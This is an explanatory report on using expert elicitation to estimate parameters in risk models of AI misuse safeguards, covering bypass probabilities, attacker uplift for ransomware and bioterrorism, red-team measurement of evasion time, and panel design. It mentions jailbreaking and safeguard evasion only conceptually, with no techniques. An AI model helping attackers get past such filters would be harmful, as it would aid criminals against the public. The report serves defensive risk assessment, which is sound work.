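# Expert elicitation of parameters in quantitative models of AI safeguard effectiveness

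## Why risk models of AI safeguards rely on expert judgement

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to reduce misuse of an AI model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter users' inputs and the model's outputs, monitor accounts for abuse, and reserve some capabilities for vetted customers. Safeguards cost money and hinder some legitimate users, so developers and regulators want to know how much harm each one prevents. A quantitative risk model is a way to estimate this. Its builders divide the path from an AI model to harm into steps, assign a number to each step, and calculate the total harm with and without the safeguard.

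Nobody has measured the most important parameters in risk models of AI safeguards. Since 2025, several research groups have instead estimated them by asking experts, mostly specialists in cybersecurity or biology and forecasters with good track records. This is usually called structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgements, with stated uncertainty, from several experts.

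### What a risk model computes

Risk here combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihoods and severities to those steps. The paper argues that estimates need scenarios to give a coherent picture of the risk, and that scenarios alone are little help in choosing between options.

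To model the risk from criminals who want an AI model's help with ransomware, the modeller has to know how many groups would seek this help in a year and how often. The modeller also needs the bypass probability, which is the chance that a group gets the harmful help despite the safeguards. Two other parameters are the damage that a successful attack does and the uplift, which is the increase in the attackers' chance of success, number of attempts or harm done that comes from using AI. The model starts from a baseline risk, the harm per year to expect if the attackers had no useful help from AI. The residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place.

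The simplest summary of such a model is likelihood times harm, the average loss expected in a year. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) calls that product insufficient because a risk-averse decision maker gives more weight to the extremes than to the average. A probability distribution shows the extremes because it gives the probability of each possible value of a quantity.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a type of AI-assisted attack costs $1 million in 90% of years, $100 million in 9% and $10 billion in 1%. The median, the value in the middle of the distribution, is $1 million. The mean, which weights every value by its probability, is about $110 million, of which $100 million comes from the 1% case. A safeguard that prevents all the damage in half of the $10 billion years lowers the mean by $50 million but does not change the median. Another safeguard, which prevents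 the damage in all of the $1 million years but no others, lowers the median to zero and the mean by less than $1 million. If the aim is to prevent damage, comparing the medians would lead to choosing the wrong safeguard.

Experts are also unsure about the inputs, and they usually express this with a 90% interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For example, an expert might estimate the probability of bypassing a filter at 10%, with a 90% interval from 2% to 40%. Over many questions, about nine in ten of a well-calibrated expert's intervals will contain the true value. To carry the uncertainty through to the result, modellers run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input from the experts' distributions, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times.

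### Why nobody can look the numbers up

There is almost no record of biological weapons attacks to consult. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk, but this bound does not help determine whether a particular filter removes a tenth of the risk or nine tenths.

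Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data for the baseline, but the role of AI is much harder to see. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who reviewed the available sources and found problems with all of them. Incident records often lack detail on the tools involved. Common software vulnerability trackers typically do not record a contribution by AI, even where another source confirms it. Damage estimates for past attacks vary widely between sources.

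Attackers also do not publish their failures. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware, gets a refusal and gives up will not appear in an incident database, nor will someone who gets the malware but fails to break in. Without a count of these failures, researchers can't calculate how often attempts succeed. The chatbot's developer can count the requests its filters blocked, but it can't easily tell which came from serious attackers, or how many of those attackers went on to get the same help from another company's model.

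Experiments provide some of the missing evidence. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do at a task with and without access to an AI model, using a separate group for each condition. Murray and colleagues rate these studies among the most comprehensive evidence available, but also as expensive, limited to one model, and soon out of date. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are far cheaper, but they mainly show whether a capability exists. The workshop participants did not regard them as a measure of how likely or how damaging its use would be.

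Timing also limits the available evidence. Developers have to choose safeguards before they release a model, when no incident involving it can have occurred, and regulators may ask about models that nobody has built yet. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers make AI part of their ordinary work, attacks carried out without it will become increasingly hard to find, leaving less of a baseline for measuring what AI adds.

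They describe the growing use of elicitation as partly a "compensatory mechanism" for weak evaluations, and warn that relying on it too heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. They also note that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from, which seems right and limits what elicitation can do. Experts can combine a handful of incident reports, a benchmark score and some experience of how criminals work in a way that no formula would, but they are guessing if they have none of these.

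### Delphi and the reactor studies

Other fields faced the same shortage of data long before AI, and nuclear war was an early case. Hanea, Hemming and Nane, in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe the general situation as one where critical decisions must be made even though data are absent or uninformative.

In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military, developed the Delphi method of questioning experts. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey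 and Helmer, 1963) describes how the researchers gave the experts a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback of opinions between rounds, hoping to reach the most reliable consensus the group could offer.

In the basic design, which is still used, experts answer separately, see anonymised answers and reasons from the rest of the group, and may then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to make them respond to an argument rather than to the rank of whoever made it. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that opinions usually converged strongly, with a wide spread in the first round shrinking in each later one.

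A group can converge on a wrong number as easily as on a right one. RAND itself later published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which argued that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had established its principles and methods as "scientifically tenable".

In 1975, the US government's Reactor Safety Study divided nuclear reactor accidents into chains of smaller failures and estimated the probability of each, using expert judgement where failure records were insufficient. Critics objected to how it did this, and the study also lacked a comprehensive uncertainty analysis. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed it with *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), which covered five American power plants. Its analysts selected the issues they expected to contribute most to the risk and put them to experts through a formal, documented process. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*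 counts that process among the study's major contributions.

The reasoning behind the use of expert judgement in NUREG-1150 applies to AI almost unchanged. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on the NUREG-1150 method, explains that some of the phenomena in reactor accidents were too rare or too severe to be settled by observation, so the people who had studied them were the best available source.

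The practice then became routine in nuclear regulation. Analysts have used it to estimate how often large pipes break, how likely operators are to make mistakes, and how likely a volcanic event is at a proposed waste repository. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024, states that elicitation does not necessarily create knowledge and is no substitute for collecting data where that is practical. Its aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of what the technical community thinks. The community that studies AI misuse is much younger than the one that studies reactors, which can draw on decades of operating experience. Its views may therefore not be very close to the truth, even if elicitation represents them faithfully.

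### AI risk models since 2025

Experts had given opinions on AI safeguards before 2025, but generally not in a form that a risk model could use. For example, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 safety measures would be effective. Agreement was highest for incident reporting and the sharing of security information, at 70 to 91% depending on the type of risk, and was 62 to 87% for third-party audits before release. These percentages show how many experts think a measure works but not how much it would help, so a measure that everyone expects to help slightly would score higher than one that most experts expect to help enormously.

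In 2025 researchers began asking experts to estimate the quantities themselves. The most detailed method comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Murray and colleagues cite nuclear practice as a precedent and use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a two-round variant of Delphi. They first set the baseline from historical rates and case studies, then ask experts how each number would change with AI, tying the question to a benchmark. For example, an expert might have to imagine a language model that can reliably solve a certain coding task but nothing harder, and estimate the chance that a crime group with full access to it could develop a given type of malware. Experts can therefore give estimates for a model that may not exist yet, but they must reason about something none of them has used.

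An estimate that assumes "full access" describes the threat without safeguards, so the effect of a refusal or a filter needs a separate estimate. Touzet and colleagues name the failure of a safeguard as one of the events that specialists could be asked about.

As a small check on their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to review, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and a planted error is easier to catch than an honest estimate that is off by a factor of three.

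Few experts know both the attack domain and the current state of AI, so some studies turn to superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought such forecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimates. It is still unclear whether they can judge something as technical as the uplift at one step of a cyberattack.

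### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Regulation creates part of the demand for these numbers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code requires companies that sign to model each systemic risk, such as cyber offence or help with biological weapons, using methods that are at least state of the art, and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

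The chapter allows risk estimates to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and its examples range from a single word such as "moderate" to a table of percentage ranges against ranges of damage in euros. It mentions expert panels only in a list of possible ways to gather background information. The tiers that companies use to decide whether a risk is acceptable must refer to what the model can do, and may also include risk estimates.

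When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty about how well its mitigations work, including the possibility that someone circumvents or disables them. It probably cannot choose a sensible margin without some idea of the bypass probability, whether or not it writes the figure down. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define "state of the art", and they find no consensus on what the term means for risk modelling. If elicited estimates became normal practice, a company offering only the word "moderate" might have trouble arguing that its method qualifies, though this is a guess about how the rules will develop.

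The question has become more pressing since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

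### Three open questions

How much weight elicited numbers deserve in such decisions depends partly on how experts influence one another. Delphi panels tend to converge, and their agreement deserves much more weight if it comes from a good argument than if it comes from a dislike of being the outlier.

If experts' 90% intervals run from negligible to catastrophic harm, a model built on them may accurately reflect their uncertainty but be useless for making decisions. Narrow intervals may be overconfident, which is hard to check because the outcomes that could reveal it are the ones everyone is trying to prevent.

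A risk model's estimates may be useful for ranking safeguards even if their absolute values are unreliable. Jackson and colleagues think that, in principle, two models could disagree widely about annual damage and still agree that one intervention is better than another. If an expert overestimates the number of attackers tenfold, the estimated benefit of every safeguard against those attackers rises by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. A misjudged bypass probability can change the ranking because it can inflate the estimated benefit of one safeguard but not another.

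## The quantities experts are asked to estimate

Some of the most detailed risk models do not include a bypass probability, so it cannot affect a ranking of safeguards based on them. Their builders wanted to estimate how much risk AI adds, which requires different inputs from estimating how much of that risk a filter removes.

### Actors, attempts, success and damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each kind has its own model, but the formula is always the same:

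Annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

AI can change all four factors. It may draw in people who could not attack before, let existing groups attack more often, get them past a step where they used to fail, or help them find data worth a larger ransom.

The modellers divide the probability of success most finely. They list the steps of an attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assume that the attack succeeds only if every step does. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and the computer multiplies these estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly breaks AI-assisted phishing into measurable variables. Both groups use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability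 of each event depends on the events that feed into it.

One of SaferAI's models covers criminal groups of about ten people who use ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Without AI, the chances of success at five of the main technical steps are 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, for a combined chance of about 11%. About 30% of the breached firms then pay. With the most likely values of 10 groups and 200 attempts each, this gives roughly 200 successful intrusions and 60 ransom payments a year.

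These baseline values mix data with assumptions. To count the groups, the modellers started from about 700 affiliates, the crews that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. That figure is an extrapolation, based partly on one gang, LockBit, which had 193 affiliates at its height. The modellers assumed that about a third were ten-person groups and that 40% of those targeted firms of the right size. From published statistics, they estimated that 40% of the remaining groups both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of break-ins start from a software vulnerability. The result is about 10 groups, with a 90% interval from 1 to 40.

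The number of attempts was harder to estimate because almost nobody records failures. Murray and colleagues estimated 150 a year from a group's available working time, 350 from the number of known successes, and 400 from the payouts a group would need to stay in business. They settled on 200. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, and would double if the true rate were 5%. The number of successful attacks is somewhat better grounded than the number of attempts or the success rate, because victims and police see successes.

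One cybersecurity expert reviewed this baseline. Nine others then estimated how ten factors in the ransomware model would change if the attackers had AI of a given ability. The equivalent estimates for the other eight models came from language models simulating experts.

Bioterrorism has far less history to draw on. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. Righetti, who has also co-written a model of AI-enabled computer worms, multiplies six factors:

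- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti rates the evidence as high for the first and last factors, medium for the practical obstacles and low for the other three. If AI could capably coach people through both laboratory work and planning, the model's annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Because three of the factors it multiplies together have little evidence behind them, the model's estimates could be far off. The 90% interval for the higher death toll runs from about 1,000 to 305,000.

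### Adding the bypass probability

Both risk models assume that no safeguard hinders attackers. Righetti labels the estimates as applying before mitigation. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they got around its safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. This sets the bypass probability at 100%. They explain that even leading AI models were still prone to jailbreaking (being manipulated into giving answers they should refuse), so determined attackers could probably get most of what they wanted. That may have been a fair description of 2025, but nobody can use either risk model to judge a safeguard without adding an estimate of the bypass probability.

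In an invented example, attackers make 200 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, and each success costs $100 million. An attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.4% chance with an unprotected model. The baseline risk is 200 × 0.1% × $100 million, or $20 million a year. With the unprotected model, the risk is $80 million a year.

The developer now adds a filter with a bypass probability of 20%. Attackers who get past it have a 0.4% chance of success, while the other 80% fall back to 0.1%. The average is 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.16%, which gives a residual risk of $32 million. Other bypass probabilities give these results:

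| Bypass probability | Residual risk per year | Absolute risk reduction | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | $60 million | 75% |
| 5% | $23 million | $57 million | 71% |
| 20% | $32 million | $48 million | 60% |
| 50% | $50 million | $30 million | 38% |
| 100% | $80 million | $0 | 0% |

Each percentage point of bypass probability adds $0.6 million to the residual risk. Even a perfect filter leaves the $20 million in harm that attackers would cause anyway. If an expert gives a 90% interval from 2% to 40% for the bypass probability, the residual risk ranges from about $21 million to $44 million, even with the other inputs held fixed.

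At a bypass probability of 20%, the filter removes 60% of the total risk but 80% of the $60 million that AI adds. Both percentages are correct, so an expert asked only "how much does this reduce the risk?" could be estimating either.

Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version of their model could include access as another factor. The bypass probability should multiply only the $60 million that AI adds. Multiplying the whole $80 million by 20% gives $16 million, which is less than the baseline risk and would mean that the filter also stops attackers who never use AI.

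The example also assumes that blocked attackers have no other useful AI. If they can switch to another company's model that gives them a 0.3% chance of success, the average chance of success with the filter in place is 0.32% and the residual risk is $64 million. The filter is as hard to bypass as before, but it now prevents $16 million of damage a year instead of $48 million.

### Time as the obstacle

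A bypass probability covers only whether an attacker gains access, but many safeguards mainly slow attackers down. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) based their model on this delay in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

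The model has a curve for the chance that an attempt succeeds, depending on how much time the attacker invests. There is one curve for a world without the assistant, one for the unprotected assistant and one for the assistant with safeguards. Experts also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep going, since a high chance of success after a year matters little if everybody gives up after a month. The annual risk is:

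R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Clymer and colleagues calculate R with the safeguarded assistant and subtract R without any assistant, which leaves the annual risk that the assistant adds despite its safeguards. (Their printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains the curve for the unprotected one, evidently by mistake.)

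Safeguards shift the curve to the right. If an attacker needs r answers from the assistant and can use Q answers per day, the work takes r/Q days with the unprotected model. With safeguards, it takes r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, where E(r) is the number of days spent getting the r requests past the safeguards.

To illustrate with invented numbers, an attacker using an unprotected assistant might have no chance of success after two weeks, a 1% chance after four, 2% after six and 5% after twelve. If half of the attackers give up after four weeks and the other half after twelve, the average chance is 3%. If safeguards take as long to evade as the work itself takes, an attacker has done only two weeks of work after four weeks, and six after twelve. The chances fall to zero and 2%, and the average to 1%. The safeguards have removed two thirds of the risk, although a patient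 attacker can still get every answer.

The developer measures E(r) with a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards. Each member works through a set of harmful requests, and graders score from 0 to 1 how helpful the answers are compared with the unprotected model's. The developer uses a separate test to estimate how much time account bans would add. E(r) is the only one of the quantitative model's seven inputs that comes from testing the safeguards. Experts supply the other six, two of them with help from tests of the AI's capabilities.

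| Model | Mostly measured | Mostly judged or elicited | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI ransomware model | Some baseline data on gangs, attack methods and payments | Missing baseline values, and all changes due to AI | Assumed to succeed |
| Bioterrorism model | Number of people with relevant education, deaths in natural pandemics | Laboratory and practical success, share who try, chance of an epidemic | Assumed to succeed |
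| Safety-case model | Time needed to evade safeguards | Attempts, damage, time attackers will invest, success with and without AI, rate of requests | Enters as extra time |

The measured input is of little use without the elicited ones. In the invented example, the same safeguards would remove 60% of the risk if every attacker were willing to spend twelve weeks, and all of it if every attacker gave up after four. A developer could therefore run an excellent red-team test and still badly misjudge the benefit, because nobody knows how long attackers will persist.

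Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They accept that some of its assumptions are false but think developers can make all of them conservative, so that they overstate the risk. One assumption seems to need a correction to be conservative. In the model, attackers keep making the same requests however long evasion takes, so a strong enough safeguard pushes their chance of success below what it would be without AI. In reality, they would stop using the assistant. Unless the modeller sets the no-AI curve as a floor, they credit the safeguard with preventing attacks that do not depend on the assistant, which is the same error as multiplying the whole $80 million by the bypass probability.

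### Where a safeguard enters

Identity checks and customer vetting affect who gets access. In the simple example, they lower the bypass probability, which experts can estimate as the share of attackers who end up with useful help.

Refusals and filters often delay an attacker who eventually succeeds. In Clymer and colleagues' model, the delay lowers the chance of success within the time available. In SaferAI's model, it would probably also reduce the number of attempts, because the estimate of 150 attempts a year is based on about five person-days of work per attempt. If AI halved this work, attackers could make more attempts, and a safeguard that used up the saved time would bring the number back down.

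A filter may also let through an answer that is vague or incomplete. The attacker has in a sense bypassed the safeguard, but is less likely to succeed than with the unprotected model. To represent such cases with a single bypass probability, the modeller has to decide how useful an answer must be to count as a bypass.

Monitoring can deter people from trying, or lead to their arrest before they finish. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed and count a ban only as lost time, so their model leaves out deterrence, which could matter a good deal. If monitoring deterred attackers from making 50 of the 200 attempts in the earlier example, the residual risk would fall from $32 million to $24 million with the bypass probability still at 20%. If they still made those 50 attempts but without AI, the risk would fall much less.

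Experts can easily count the same effect twice. An expert might lower the number of attempts because identity checks deter attackers, and then lower the bypass probability to account for the same deterred attackers. SaferAI's modellers faced a similar problem with attackers' efforts to avoid detection, which affect almost every step of an attack. They did not include these efforts as a separate step in the ransomware model because the success probabilities for the other steps already reflected them.

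### Fixing what a number refers to

The definition of "attempt" can change an estimate by orders of magnitude. One source that Murray and colleagues consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which they calculate is about 160,000 a year for each person involved. That count probably included every phishing email or automated scan. In their own model, they use 200 a year for a whole group, because an attempt starts only when the attackers try to break in through a vulnerability they have already found. Either definition can work, but combining the number of attempts from one with the success rate from the other would give an absurd result.

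The term "actor" is also unclear. The 10 actors in SaferAI's ransomware model are criminal groups that already carry out attacks of this type, while Righetti starts with about 220 million people, almost none of whom would ever consider an attack. An expert needs to know which population a question covers and how skilled and well funded its members are, because a filter that stops most novices may barely slow down a professional group.

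The bypass probability needs a stated period and unit, such as a single request or an attacker. If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 20% chance of working, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. Two experts who agree completely about the filter could therefore answer 20% and 89% if one is thinking of a single request and the other of a determined attacker over a year. It also matters whether one success gives the attacker everything they need or whether each step of the attack requires another bypass.

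The safeguard also changes over the period. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates the filters every 24 hours, while users may find and share new ways around them. The researchers simulated a case in which a method that defeats all the safeguards suddenly becomes available. With their illustrative inputs, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. An estimate for the day of release could be far too low for the rest of the year, or too high if the developer fixes weaknesses quickly.

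The question must also specify the AI model, or at least its abilities. SaferAI does this with benchmark tasks. Righetti uses the result of a hypothetical randomised trial in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who complete a specified virus-laboratory procedure within three months. This is easier to picture than "significant help to novices", and researchers could run the trial to check whether a real model meets the condition.

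Estimates of attack success also depend on assumptions about defenders, which are easy to overlook. Murray and colleagues do not model how defenders might respond to AI-assisted attacks, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt AI faster. An expert who expects firms to use the same AI to find and fix their weaknesses will give a lower success rate than one who imagines today's defences, even if they agree about the attackers. Experts may not follow an assumption about defences even when it is written down. The ransomware scenario specifies firms that generally get the basics of security right, yet one argument in the experts' discussion was that most small firms have terrible defences.

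Experts estimating damage also need to know whether to estimate the damage from a typical attack or the average across attacks. Murray and colleagues explain in their methodology paper that their intervals express uncertainty about the average, not the variation from one attack to the next. If an expert instead gives the range of losses in individual attacks, readers could not tell this from the numbers.

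A well-defined question about a filter might therefore read: "Suppose the developer updates the filter daily and firms' defences stay as they are now. Of the ten-person ransomware groups that try to use this model during 2027, what share will at least once get help from it that is nearly as useful for breaking into a firm as the unprotected model's help would be?" A shorter question would leave gaps that experts would fill in different ways.

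Dividing a broad quantity into smaller ones does not always help. Murray and colleagues keep splitting a parameter until they think an expert can estimate it, but they warn that experts may picture different mechanisms for the parts, so that the combined estimates do not describe a coherent attack. An expert who judges a whole stage at once can allow for routes that the modellers did not list. Precision also narrows what an estimate covers. Murray and colleagues found that credible scenarios had to be so detailed that they gave up on estimating total risk, the figure they say decision makers would ideally have.

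## Choosing the experts

An expert answering the question about ransomware groups and a filter has to know how persistent such groups are, how the filter works, and whether a vague answer from the AI would still help someone break into a firm. A criminologist, a safeguard engineer and a professional hacker might each know one of these well and have to guess at the other two.

### What each parameter requires

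The numbers of attackers and attempts depend mainly on motives and resources. Police investigators, terrorism scholars and analysts who follow criminal forums know most about these, and intelligence services probably hold relevant evidence that their staff cannot share. Practical experience matters more for estimating the chance of success at a technical step, because someone who has broken into company networks or grown viruses in a laboratory knows where beginners get stuck.

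Estimating uplift also requires knowledge of AI. An excellent virologist who last tried a chatbot in 2024 would have a poor idea of how much help one gives now. Estimating the bypass probability requires another kind of knowledge, namely how filters and account bans work, how people get around them, and how quickly developers fix the gaps.

Estimating the harm from an attack calls for epidemiologists if the attack starts a pandemic, and economists if it shuts down companies. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, modelled self-spreading malware that destroys or encrypts data. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters how capable and how willing different attackers were. But they set the damage per attack themselves, because they thought estimating it required knowledge of economics more than of cybersecurity.

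### One panel or several

Usually a single panel answers all the questions. In SaferAI's ransomware study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated all ten factors for each of five levels of AI ability. Each expert gave 50 best guesses, with a range and reasons for each, and then took part in a second round. Murray and colleagues noticed some lapses. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline value without it, as if the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels.

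The nine also disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success at technical steps. One would expect this if their field was hackers' methods rather than criminal economics. The difference may also arise because a probability cannot exceed 100% while the other quantities have no upper limit, which is the simpler explanation Murray and colleagues offer.

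Righetti's bioterrorism panel had a wider range of expertise. Its six specialists included a scholar of unconventional weapons, a biochemist who had run a homeland security consultancy, a biostatistician, and a researcher who builds AI systems for science. Each still estimated every parameter, and Righetti compared the medians with his own figures. A median gives the person who knows most about a parameter no more weight than anyone else. If five panellists put the deaths from an epidemic at 1 million and the only one who has studied epidemics says 10 million, the median is 1 million.

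The alternative is to give each parameter to people who know about it. NUREG-1150, the American reactor study, used separate panels, including one on the pressure that an accident would put on the containment building and another on how the building would respond. A model of an AI safeguard could similarly have separate panels for attackers' behaviour, the technical steps, bypass and damage. Each expert would have far fewer questions to answer, and might be more likely to agree to take part.

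Using separate panels takes more people. Four panels of six would need 24 experts, and at SaferAI's acceptance rate the organisers would have to approach about 115. The panels also have to imagine the same attack. If the crime specialists think of patient professionals while the safeguard engineers think of bored teenagers, the product of their estimates won't apply to either group. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving every panel the same written scenario and holding a joint meeting before anyone gives an estimate.

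Separate panels also rule out a technique that Murray and colleagues use in their simulation, because no expert answers every question. Each run of their simulation takes all its values from one expert, which preserves any tendency that expert has to be pessimistic about several factors at once.

### Who took part

SaferAI looked for people with an established track record in cybersecurity or experience of similar studies. It approached 43 people, and nine accepted. Murray and colleagues call this a convenience sample, meaning that the experts were selected for their availability rather than to represent a profession. They used human experts for only one of their nine models, partly because suitable people were hard to find and partly because the process takes each expert weeks or months.

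Halstead and Righetti also used a convenience sample for the worm survey, which they ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 on average. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters responded in July and August 2025, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. The second wave, the following winter, again had 13 superforecasters but only four experts.

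With four experts, the median lies halfway between the second and third answers, so it can move a long way if one person changes their mind. The questions in the second wave also covered 12 months instead of three. A difference between the two expert medians could therefore come from changed opinions, the loss of half the group or the new question, and it would be hard to tell which.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger group of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional body for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Most of the experts (78%) had a doctorate,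 and their most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%).

Of these experts, 27 (59%) said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, 24% only biosecurity, and 17% only laboratory work. The mixture is useful because people at biosecurity think tanks presumably chose their jobs out of concern about the danger, while many laboratory biologists did not. None of the three categories covers knowledge of AI.

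Righetti's panel was much smaller, with six specialists and five superforecasters. The specialists were again people the researcher could easily reach, but Righetti deliberately chose some whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in the larger biorisk survey, and Righetti did not know their opinions beforehand. Choosing forecasters this way makes it harder for a researcher to pick, even by accident, people who agree. The specialists received $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each for about five hours' work.

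Experts do not always drop out as they did from the worm survey. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a laboratory trial, and 65 of them returned for a second survey three months later.

| Study | Subject | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Ransomware | 9 | None |
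| Righetti | Bioterrorism | 6 | 5 |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemics | 46 | 22 |
| Halstead and Righetti | Computer worms | 8, then 4 | 13, then 13 |
| Parry and colleagues | Laboratory trial and epidemics | 30 in biosecurity, 17 in virology | 30 |

These studies are less independent of one another than the table suggests. Righetti worked on three of them, and the Forecasting Research Institute was involved in four. Murray and colleagues thank Halstead among their advisers and reviewers, and Halstead and Righetti thank two of SaferAI's co-authors for comments or discussions. The field is small and there is nothing improper about these ties, but agreement between two of the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers were unconnected.

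Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that meaningful estimates require people who understand both AI and the threat, and that such people are even rarer than ordinary domain experts, who are already scarce. Often some people know about AI and others know about the threat, which is an argument for assembling teams instead of searching for individuals who know both. Jackson and colleagues expect an understanding of how AI works in practice to become more common with time.

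For now, some researchers do without a panel. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) set the parameters of their cyber model themselves and present them as illustrations. They write that a mature version would use estimates from the IDEA protocol, along with incident data and audits of safeguards. For biological risks, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

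Anterola and colleagues took one type of attacker's chance of success at each step from SaferAI's ransomware model. If others keep borrowing from that model, thresholds for a whole industry could come to depend on the judgement of nine people.

### Conflicts of interest

Most people who know a lot about bypass probabilities work for AI developers, companies that sell filters, or evaluators whom developers hire. Developers' employees may want their company's safeguards to look strong. Filter vendors gain if customers believe that the threat is large and that the filter works.

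The effects of these two biases multiply. In the earlier invented example, AI added $60 million a year to the risk, and a filter with a 20% bypass probability removed $48 million of it. A panel that estimated twice the added risk and half the bypass probability would put the filter's benefit at $108 million a year.

Evaluators have mixed incentives, because they could lose a client by giving a harsh verdict, but a large risk means more demand for testing. Researchers who depend on grants from funders worried about AI may find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small. Many of them were probably worried before they applied, so the money may not have changed their views, but a panel full of grantees would still lean toward high estimates of risk.

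A panellist who also co-writes the report has a stake in the model's success. SaferAI's paper has outside co-authors from universities, Cisco and Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers. Such people bring knowledge that the core team lacks, but readers need to know whether any of them also supplied estimates. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that some of their experts had commented on drafts of the report, which may have introduced bias. Righetti names all 11 respondents and gives the specialists' employers, but keeps individual answers anonymous. That seems a good compromise, since readers can judge the panel's interests and the panellists can still be frank.

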